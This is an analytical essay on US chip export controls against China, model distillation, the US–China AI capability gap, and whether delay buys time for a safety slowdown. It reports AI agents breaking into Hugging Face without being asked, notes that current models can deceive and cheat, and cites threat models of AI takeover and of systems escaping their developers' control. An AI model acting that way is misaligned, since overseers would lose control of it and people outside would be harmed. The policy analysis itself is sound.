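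American companies say that Chinese developers have distilled their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and in February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was still finding ways around its restrictions. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published the same month, accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

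Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. DeepSeek said during *Nature*'s review of the R1 paper that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages it trained on may have included text generated by those models. The two accounts concern different companies' models and partly different periods, so they do not contradict each other.

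If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of a 30-trillion-token pretraining set. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but plenty to teach a pretrained model to write code or use software tools. Chinese developers therefore still need chips for pretraining, and distillation mainly saves them research and data for the later stages.

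Efforts to stop distillation grew during 2026. Anthropic built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use and tightened its checks on new accounts. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reported to be sharing information about attempts to distil their models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Later that month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to share intelligence with the companies.

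These measures can make distillation harder but probably cannot stop it. Heavy use does not prove that a customer is distilling a model, since ordinary customers may also ask thousands of difficult programming questions, and a banned user can return through a reseller in another country. Companies can hide a model's detailed reasoning and show only a summary, as OpenAI has done since 2024, which makes the answers less useful for training. The only sure defence is not to release the model, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, such as the internal OpenAI model in Cotra and Denain's chart. But a company that withholds its best model gives up the income from selling it.

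### Whether methods can be kept secret

Centrifuge designs spread despite secrecy, although the drawings Khan stole lacked manufacturing details and were hard to use without them. Training methods are harder to protect because a competitor needs much less to use them. An engineer who changes jobs can remember the main idea, and a new employer that already has chips can test it within days. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. He says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, and a cluster of that size was enough for about half of the innovations on Barnett's list.

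Competitors can also rediscover a method once they know it exists. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own method for training a comparable model. Small companies can also make large gains on their own. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the American start-up matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million.

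A company can keep its cleaned and selected data secret more easily than a simple idea, and if Patel and Han are right, data has been the larger source of gains, at least for small models. Leading companies also know which ideas still work in very large training runs. According to Scher, practitioners say that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail at scale. A developer with few chips cannot easily repeat the large-scale tests, so secrecy protects this knowledge best when chip denial is also working.

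The delay formula can express the value of secrecy. If a leader's private methods are three times as efficient as those available to a rival, they add as much to its lead as three times the chips would, about seven months at the illustrative rates. The leader keeps this advantage only while the methods stay secret. If o1's methods had been three times as efficient as those available to rivals, DeepSeek's publication would have ended the advantage before the seven months were up.

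Before OpenAI released its loss record, it weighed the risk of helping competitors. Pachocki writes that the figures give them a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that shared safety measures are urgent enough to outweigh the concern. Governments with nuclear programs faced a similar choice when they declassified research for civil use. They could publish much of it and still refuse to export the uranium, whereas any developer that already has the chips can use a published training method right away.

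## What Chinese AI since 2022 shows

The delay formula estimates how long a shortage of chips should delay AI developers. Its estimates can be checked against the models that Chinese developers have released since 2022, because anyone with access to a model can test how good it is. Estimates of the compute behind the models are less precise than these tests, and signs of a chip shortage can have several causes. Company statements are the weakest evidence, because what companies say can help or hurt them.

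### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The most careful estimates of the capability gap use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Analysts give many tasks to many models, then estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In the simplest version, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. With all the models on one scale, analysts can look up when American models first reached the level of a new Chinese one.

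Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a version of this method. Every leading model on it since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. The table adds results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and from its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The figure for Kimi K3 comes from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, in which the blogger scaling01 (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to early test results.

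| Chinese model | Released | American model of about the same level | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 months | Epoch AI scores |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4 months | Epoch AI scores |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 7 months | Epoch AI scores |
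| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 5 months | scaling01 |

The lag rises and falls partly because developers release models at intervals. Alibaba's model of July 2025 and Moonshot's of November 2025 had almost the same score, so the best Chinese score barely changed in those four months while American models improved. Each row gives the lag on the day the Chinese model was released, when it is smallest.

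News reports often express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June. By October it was around 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper.

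A model can score within a few per cent of another and still be eight months behind it. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within seven points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six of nine tests, mostly because both models got nearly everything right. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three, which covered abstract puzzles, hacking, and rewriting software in another programming language. The puzzles and the rewriting tasks are not public, so developers could not easily train for them.

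DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance. CAISI may not be independent, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but its results are close to Epoch AI's.

Kimi K3 caused the most disagreement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* scaling01 also finds a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on a popular index from the firm Artificial Analysis. But that index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3.

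British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The leading American models achieved full exploits, meaning that they could run any code on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

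These lags all measure the time since American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. Reaching the current leaders' level can take longer. On Epoch AI's index, the best models with published weights, mostly Chinese, have been four months, or 8 points, behind the leading models since January 2026. The leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. A follower improving at that rate would need seven months to gain 8 points.

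### Models the public cannot use

Public tests leave out models that developers have not released to the public. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company gave it to selected organisations in April and released Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public on 9 June. For three and a half months, the best public models were therefore behind what Anthropic was using in-house.

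scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027. That would be about 9 to 11 months after the limited release, or 10 to 12 months after Anthropic's staff got it. Both figures are much larger than the five months for Kimi K3.

The advantage of the restricted model, Mythos Preview, depended on the task. In CAISI's exploit-building tests, it scored 57 per cent, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. On rewriting software, Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as either. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know little about them.

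### The compute behind the models

Epoch AI estimates how much compute developers used to train many of these models.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Confidence in the estimate | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 139 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 139 |
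| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with a fifth of GPT-4's compute but scored far higher, because methods had improved over more than two years. GPT-5 was trained with about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. For a 16-fold shortage, the delay formula gives a lag of about 18 months at the illustrative growth rates and about 11 months at Epoch AI's tenfold yearly efficiency gain, but the measured lag was seven months.

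Chinese developers may be closer to the leaders than the formula predicts because they copy the leaders' methods and data, or because training compute predicts capability poorly. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1 and got about the same score, partly because DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason through problems.

The national totals are also uncertain. Nvidia's expected output for 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, is five to eight times the 2.8 to 4.6 million that Chinese firms are thought to have, including rented chips. Not all of Nvidia's output will go to American companies, so the compute gap between the United States and China is smaller than that. Rhodium Group estimates that the gap will be about sixfold in 2027 if the main routes around the controls stay open.

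A sixfold gap would put Chinese models 12 months behind at the illustrative rates, or about seven months behind if efficiency improves tenfold a year. The second figure matches the average lag since 2023, but that could be a coincidence, because Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains, twofold to fiftyfold a year, gives lags from 16 months down to 5.

The gap between the largest Chinese and American sites is wider than the gap between the national totals. Huawei's Horinger campus has about a fourteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. If American developers use their biggest sites for single training runs, the gap between the two countries' largest runs could grow.

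### Signs of a shortage

A company that lacks chips will probably have to limit its service, raise prices or delay products. In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped taking new payments from developers for nearly three weeks because it was short of server capacity. But OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-4.5 that same month, and its chief executive said this was because it was out of chips. A sudden rush of users can exhaust a company's chips with or without export controls.

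The low prices of Chinese models are weak evidence that China has no great shortage of chips. Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a similarly capable American model on five of seven tests. But Chinese companies may accept losses to win customers, and because they publish their models' weights, American data centres can run the models too.

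The clearest signs of a slowdown date from November 2026. Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year, then return to its earlier pace in 2028.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, that month, but released the much smaller GLM-5.4 instead. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. That sum would rent about 8,600 H800s for a year at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, four times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Blackwells cost more to rent, but each one does more computation.

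It is harder to tell how much of this the American controls caused. The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, too late to explain why a model due that month wasn't ready. The News International says that American companies' measures against distillation had already held up GLM-5.5, and that the rule could delay it further. Beijing also caused part of the shortage itself by keeping most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland.

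### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's most specific statement since its founder complained about the chip ban in 2024 is in its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model. There the company says that V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute. This is fairly credible, because a company gains little by admitting a weakness in a technical paper, and cutting pretraining would be expected to reduce a model's breadth of knowledge.

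Tencent told investors in May 2025 that it had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Eighteen months later, it announced the delay. Both statements could be true, since a stock of chips that is enough for one generation of models can be too small for the next. Listed companies risk penalties for misleading investors, so their statements deserve some trust, but managers also have a motive to blame the US government rather than their own engineers.

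Anonymous sources are harder to judge. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) retells a Reuters report based on people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot. According to that report, Moonshot, which prefers to rent computing power overseas, expects the gap between its major models to double from the usual six months, and its next model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the gap as "12 months or longer".

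A start-up that needs investors would not normally want people to think its next product is a year away, so the report is more believable. But complaints of a shortage could also help persuade Beijing to admit more Nvidia chips or pay for Chinese ones.

Researchers at DeepSeek have estimated that they are three to six months behind the best American models and would fall nine months behind if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International. That implies distillation keeps them three to six months closer to those models. The estimate covers access to American models, not access to chips, although many reports treat the two restrictions together.

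### Why the gap is not the delay

Chinese models were behind before the controls began. In August 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) released GLM-130B and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many English tests. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in May 2020, so the lag was about 26 months. In 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was six months behind.

Experts' guesses show the same trend. Some put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022 (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*), and DW says China was once up to five years behind. These figures are opinions, not measurements, but both are far above the average lag since 2023.

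Other changes since 2022 must have narrowed the gap by more than any chip shortage widened it. A simple before-and-after comparison would instead suggest that the controls sped China up by more than a year, which is hard to believe because Chinese chip factories have not come close to replacing the chips the controls withheld.

ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the first chip controls and showed Chinese companies and investors what to build. Money still limited how many chips the smaller companies could buy. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, enough to buy about 4,200 H100s if it had spent all of it on them. By July 2026 investors valued the company at about $65 billion, so money was probably no longer its main constraint. The United States leads in private investment in AI, with $285.9 billion according to Caixin Global, so China would probably have had less compute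 even under free trade in chips.

China produces 41 per cent of the top AI papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index. Its engineers would have learned from published methods and improved on them regardless of the export rules.

**Distillation.** Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. That was about twelve times the number it reported in February for a partly different group of companies. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit greater efficiency for Chinese progress. If distillation really is worth three to six months, it could have hidden a delay of about that length caused by the chip controls.

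tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. They count distillation and smuggled chips in the second group. Only the part that depends on chips tells us about chip denial, and nobody has measured that part on its own.

**Delay before chip bans affect models.** DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after the United States banned exports of those chips to China. Export rules can therefore take a year or more to affect the best Chinese models. During that time, Chinese firms could also buy H20s, use smuggled chips or rent better chips abroad.

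### A rough estimate of the delay

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how much compute China would have had without the controls. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and a few smaller markets had brought in 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue in recent quarters. Chinese firms could still buy H800s in those quarters, so the sales were close to what they would have been without restrictions.

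If China had kept buying a fifth of Nvidia's output, it would have bought about 7.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, or 1.7 to 2.7 times the compute that Chinese firms are thought to have. This assumes that Nvidia makes 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and that its production has grown 2.5-fold a year, for a total of about 38 million.

| Compute without denial, compared with actual compute | Delay at threefold efficiency growth | Delay at tenfold efficiency growth | Delay if methods depend entirely on China's own compute |
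|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 3 months | 2 months | 9 months |
| 2.7 times | 7 months | 4 months | 17 months |

The measured gap sets an upper limit on the delay. American developers reached the level of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Z.ai reached it in June 2026. Unless a Chinese company would have got there before the Americans, denial cannot have delayed that capability by more than six months. The same reasoning gives limits of four to eight months for the other models in the first table. Delays of 9 or 17 months are therefore too long for the capabilities China has reached so far. This is also evidence that Chinese progress in methods does not depend entirely on Chinese chips.

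The delay from denial is probably shorter than the limit, because even with free access to chips China would have had less compute than the United States. At tenfold efficiency growth, which fits the measured gap best, China would have trailed by three to five months without denial, and denial added two to four months. For models released up to mid-2026, the most reasonable estimate of the delay is a few months.

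This estimate could easily be wrong. The delay would be shorter if Chinese companies had not kept up with the growth in American spending, or if Beijing had limited their purchases anyway. It would be longer if Chinese companies had used the extra chips to run many more experiments. Nvidia's supply was also limited, so chips sold to China would have left fewer for American companies. This would have slowed American models by a month or two at most, which affects the capability gap but not the delay.

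The estimate covers only when China's best models appeared. With 1.7 to 2.7 times less compute, China can also run proportionally fewer copies of a model, so denying chips may have reduced the use of AI in China by more than a delay of a few months suggests.

### Three readings and their predictions for 2027

People who think the controls have failed point out that the gap is only a few months and smaller than it was in 2022. Fedasiuk takes the strongest version of this view, claiming that China has caught up. If that is right, Chinese models should stay within about six months of the best public American ones in 2027, even with the new limits on renting, and developers should manage to release GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 without long delays. scaling01 finds that current trends on the Artificial Analysis index would put Chinese models ahead in late 2027, but considers that index a poor measure of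 general capability and sees no such crossing on Epoch AI's scale.

This reading rests on the size of the gap, but a six-month gap is consistent with the controls having caused a delay of anywhere from zero to six months. It also counts progress that came from American models as evidence against chip controls. Its best argument is that the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from offering models that are good enough for most customers, at lower prices.

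Others say the controls have worked, because American companies have several times as much compute. They expect the lead to grow in 2027, especially on long and difficult tasks that benefit from scale, as developers train models at much larger sites. They also expect Chinese companies to ration their services. On scaling01's trends, Anthropic's models gain 25 index points a year and Moonshot's gain about 14. If both trends continued for a year, the gap would grow by 11 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

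The weakness of this reading is that American companies spend far more than Chinese ones, so they would have had more compute even without the controls. The controls account only for the additional shortage. A large compute gap also matters less if it produces a lag of only a few months, unless what counts is how many copies of a model a country can run.

A third view is that the United States never fully tried denial. Chinese firms bought H800s and H20s lawfully, rented the newest chips abroad until November 2026 and got others from smugglers, and American companies did little to stop distillation before 2026. Supporters expect the gap to widen from about mid-2027, when models that would have used the lost compute are due, but they expect little change if officials grant most licences for rented computing.

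This explanation fits the history well, but its supporters can also use it to excuse almost any result, since no denial policy is ever complete. American governments did not use all their leverage on Pakistan either. To make the view testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how much Chinese access must fall and how far the gap should then widen.

Most forecasts from late November 2026 are for a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lag of up to nine months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes companies losing chips and distillation at once. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report, expect the restrictions to limit chip access in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up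 its own chip development.

A longer wait between models would widen the gap even if each new model were as good as planned. If Moonshot releases a major model every six months, its latest one is three months old on average. Releasing one every twelve months would raise that average to six months, adding three months to its average lag. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller, because other developers release models in between.

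By the delay formula, losing all rented chips would set China back about three months, and DeepSeek's researchers estimate that losing distillation would add three to six. Chinese models are now about six months behind, so the two losses together would widen the gap to 12 to 15 months. But companies would respond by moving chips from other work into training and looking for new ways around the restrictions. A gap of nine months to a year is therefore more likely by the end of 2027, provided that the United States enforces both measures.

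Comparing Chinese developers with one another would be more informative than measuring the national gap. The rule on renting should slow Moonshot, which relies heavily on foreign data centres, more than companies that train on chips inside China. If they all slow by about the same amount, the crackdown on distillation is a more likely cause than the loss of chips.

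## What the time gained is worth

The chip controls have probably delayed China's best models by two to four months so far, while the denial of fissile material may have set some nuclear programmes back by years. A short delay can still be worth having if something important happens before it ends.

### What changed while nuclear programmes waited

Most states could have built a bomb eventually, so slowing them down helped only if something else changed in the meantime. American troops stayed in South Korea after its government dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, and their protection gave the country less need for its own bomb. With Iran, diplomats used the time to negotiate. European governments opened talks in 2003, and the negotiations reached a deal in 2015 that kept Iran about a year from having enough material for a bomb.

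Time gained can also go to waste. North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States. The agreement collapsed in 2002, before the two countries had settled the underlying dispute, and North Korea tested a bomb four years later.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil had military governments, stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suspected each other of wanting a bomb. Relations began to improve under the generals. The two countries settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980. Argentina's defeat in the Falklands war of 1982 discredited its military rulers. The country revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant only weeks before Raúl Alfonsín took office as elected president in December 1983. Brazil returned to civilian rule in March 1985.

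That November the two presidents met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, and set up a joint group on nuclear policy. They then showed each other their most sensitive sites. President José Sarney of Brazil toured the Argentine enrichment plant in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited a Brazilian one the following April. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the Brazilian air force had dug for a nuclear test. Both governments renounced nuclear explosives two months later, and in July 1991 they agreed to create a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

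Denial explains only part of Brazil's delay. By Kemp's figures, a competent programme needs about four years to build a first bomb without foreign help, so the Brazilian project, which Hymans dates from 1978, could have succeeded by 1982. But Brazil did not announce that it could enrich uranium until September 1987. It had a severe debt crisis from 1982, and its armed services divided the work among competing projects. Suppliers' refusals added cost and time, but probably less than these problems did.

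Denial also had effects that suppliers did not intend. Argentina began its enrichment plant in 1978, the year a new American law cut off its supply of enriched uranium. But shared resentment of the supplier countries made it easier for Argentina and Brazil to cooperate.

Even a short delay could matter, because Brazil only had to reach 1985 without a bomb. From then on, both Brazil and Argentina had presidents who wanted an agreement.

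### When a few months could matter

AI is changing faster than nuclear technology did, so more can happen in a few months. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses a METR assessment which found that progress at Anthropic doubled in speed between October 2025 and October 2026. At the new speed, six months bring as much progress as a year did before.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives two reasons for wanting to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over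 computers across the internet.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Today's models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so researchers would use the time to study them and learn what goes wrong in training. Companies would have time to fix what the researchers find and let outside evaluators check the result, and the public would have time to debate how to use the technology. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers.

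Amodei's plan includes chip controls because of China. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei believes democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed. Chinese companies continuing at full speed catch up after a year, during which the Americans make six months' worth of progress. The Americans have then gained six months for safety work and used up their lead.

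On this reasoning, the present lead is too short for what Amodei wants. It is about six months according to the best tests, and six to nine months according to the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026). Amodei therefore asks the US government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. Anthropic had already told the Senate, in testimony by Chhabra (2025), that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor the United States could control.

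*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside AI companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and set a slower pace for the most advanced models. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, and he wants talks with China to go ahead with export controls in place. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei backs three bills on chips, including the MATCH Act.

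The lead might last longer than this simple arithmetic suggests, because slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*. In Gan's model, a follower that mostly copies takes a year to close a six-month gap.

Even a year may be too short to solve the technical problems. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve one another, by a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, so governments should use it to put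 a more durable regime in place. Argentina and Brazil used their time in a similar way.

### Turning chips into research speed

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, argues that the United States can slow its research without losing its lead. It treats compute as America's real advantage over China, worth more than a few months' lead in research.

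Parrack puts that advantage at about nine to one, somewhat higher than the Hoover Institution's seven to one. He puts a leading American company's advantage over a leading Chinese one at about 3.5 to one, presumably because more companies share the American total. A company with more chips can do research faster because it can run more experiments at once, and more copies of an AI model to design them. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so research speed rises more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed if both companies' models are equally good.

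Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, the estimate fits a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. The table applies that rule to an American company with 3.5 times the research compute of its Chinese rival. It gives the lead in months of progress at the rival's speed.

| Share of its research compute that the American company uses | Compute relative to the rival's | Research speed relative to the rival's | Change in its lead after a year |
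|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 11 months longer |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 | 5 months longer |
| 29% | 1 | 1 | none |
| 23% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 month shorter |

The last row is close to Larsen and Dean's cap, since under it the company in their example would cut capabilities research from 64 to 15 per cent of its compute.

In the third row, the American company keeps its lead and has 71 per cent of its research compute left for safety and security. It takes almost 23 months to make the progress it could have made in 12. By Amodei's rule, a slowdown can last only until the lead runs out, but on Parrack's figures it could last as long as the advantage in compute.

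Denial would then be worth more than the months it has added to the gap. Without it, China might have had 1.7 to 2.7 times as much compute. If its leading company had gained in proportion, the American advantage in compute would have been 1.3 to 2.1 times instead of 3.5, and the advantage in research speed would have been 1.1 to 1.4 times, which would have removed most of the room for slowing down.

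Parrack also expects a slowdown to delay companies less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise erase most of the lead overnight by stealing them.

### Three ways the compute advantage could fail

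China might pool its chips in one national project while American companies stayed separate. *CSIS's Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. Parrack answers that if China put half its compute into research, each leading American company could match that amount with a small fraction of its own compute.

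How much China would gain by pooling its compute depends on how concentrated that compute already is. Suppose the leading Chinese company has 30 per cent of the national total. A project with half the total would have 1.7 times as much compute as that company has now, and the company's American rival would need nearly half of its own compute to match it. If China pooled all its compute, it would have about as much as the American company.

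Export controls might also fail while American companies are going slowly. In Rhodium Group's least favourable scenario, the national compute gap is only threefold in 2030. If the gap between leading companies shrank in proportion, the leading American company would have about 1.2 times its rival's compute and hardly any advantage in speed. Any plan to slow down for several years that relies on a compute lead therefore needs export controls that work throughout those years.

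Finally, the United States might misjudge its position and let China pull ahead, since it would have to match a rival whose compute analysts can estimate only very roughly. Parrack answers that even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the ratio would rise to 17. Counting China's total compute as one unit, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5. But if four American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the United States would have 7 units left, and the ratio would be 14.

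### Whether the capability gap would grow

A fixed compute gap has so far produced a fairly stable capability gap. AI-assisted research could change that, because extra chips would then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Those researchers would find better methods, which would produce models that are better at research. CNAS (2025) expected compute advantages to feed this kind of cycle. At the speeds in the table, a six-month lead would grow to 17 months within a year, even if neither side's share of the world's chips changed.

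The evidence that research is speeding up is stronger than the evidence for runaway acceleration. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI tools had made them twelve times as productive, but measured progress only doubled. O'Shei's explanation is that engineers can now write and debug experiments in hours but still have to wait for chips to run them. METR withheld much of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check its assessment.

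A shortage of compute for experiments would hurt China more than the United States, so the gap between them could still grow. The model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress in methods depends on compute, gives a stronger reason to doubt that it will. Each improvement takes more experiments than the last, so the leader works on harder problems than the follower. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the lag settles at a fixed number of months. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying if AI research began to accelerate without more compute.

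### If the leader keeps racing

Months gained through denial do nothing for safety if American companies use them to build more capable models at full speed. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's effort to lead pushes its competitors to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He has committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but the company would lose customers and influence if it slowed down alone.

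Outsiders cannot easily tell what a company does with its time. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish how they divide their compute and to let independent auditors check the figures. Without something like that, a government could withhold chips from China for years and not know whether the delay had led to any safety work.

Most nuclear suppliers either had the bomb already, like the United States, or relied on an ally that did, like West Germany. They feared another country's programme, so slowing that programme reduced the danger directly. In AI, the country withholding the chips is still building the capability it fears and expects to have it first. If the main danger is a system that escapes its developers' control, denying chips to China does not postpone the danger while American companies continue at full speed. If the danger is what the Chinese government might do with advanced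 AI, chip denial works much as nuclear denial did.

### Whether denial makes an agreement harder

Argentina and Brazil negotiated as near equals, and the countries that had refused to supply them were not their rivals. But the United States is withholding chips from the government whose agreement it would need for a joint slowdown.

Beijing's first response to Amodei was hostile. On 14 September its commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, said that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a wider lead over it. Chinese experts also pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest in holding back its competitors.

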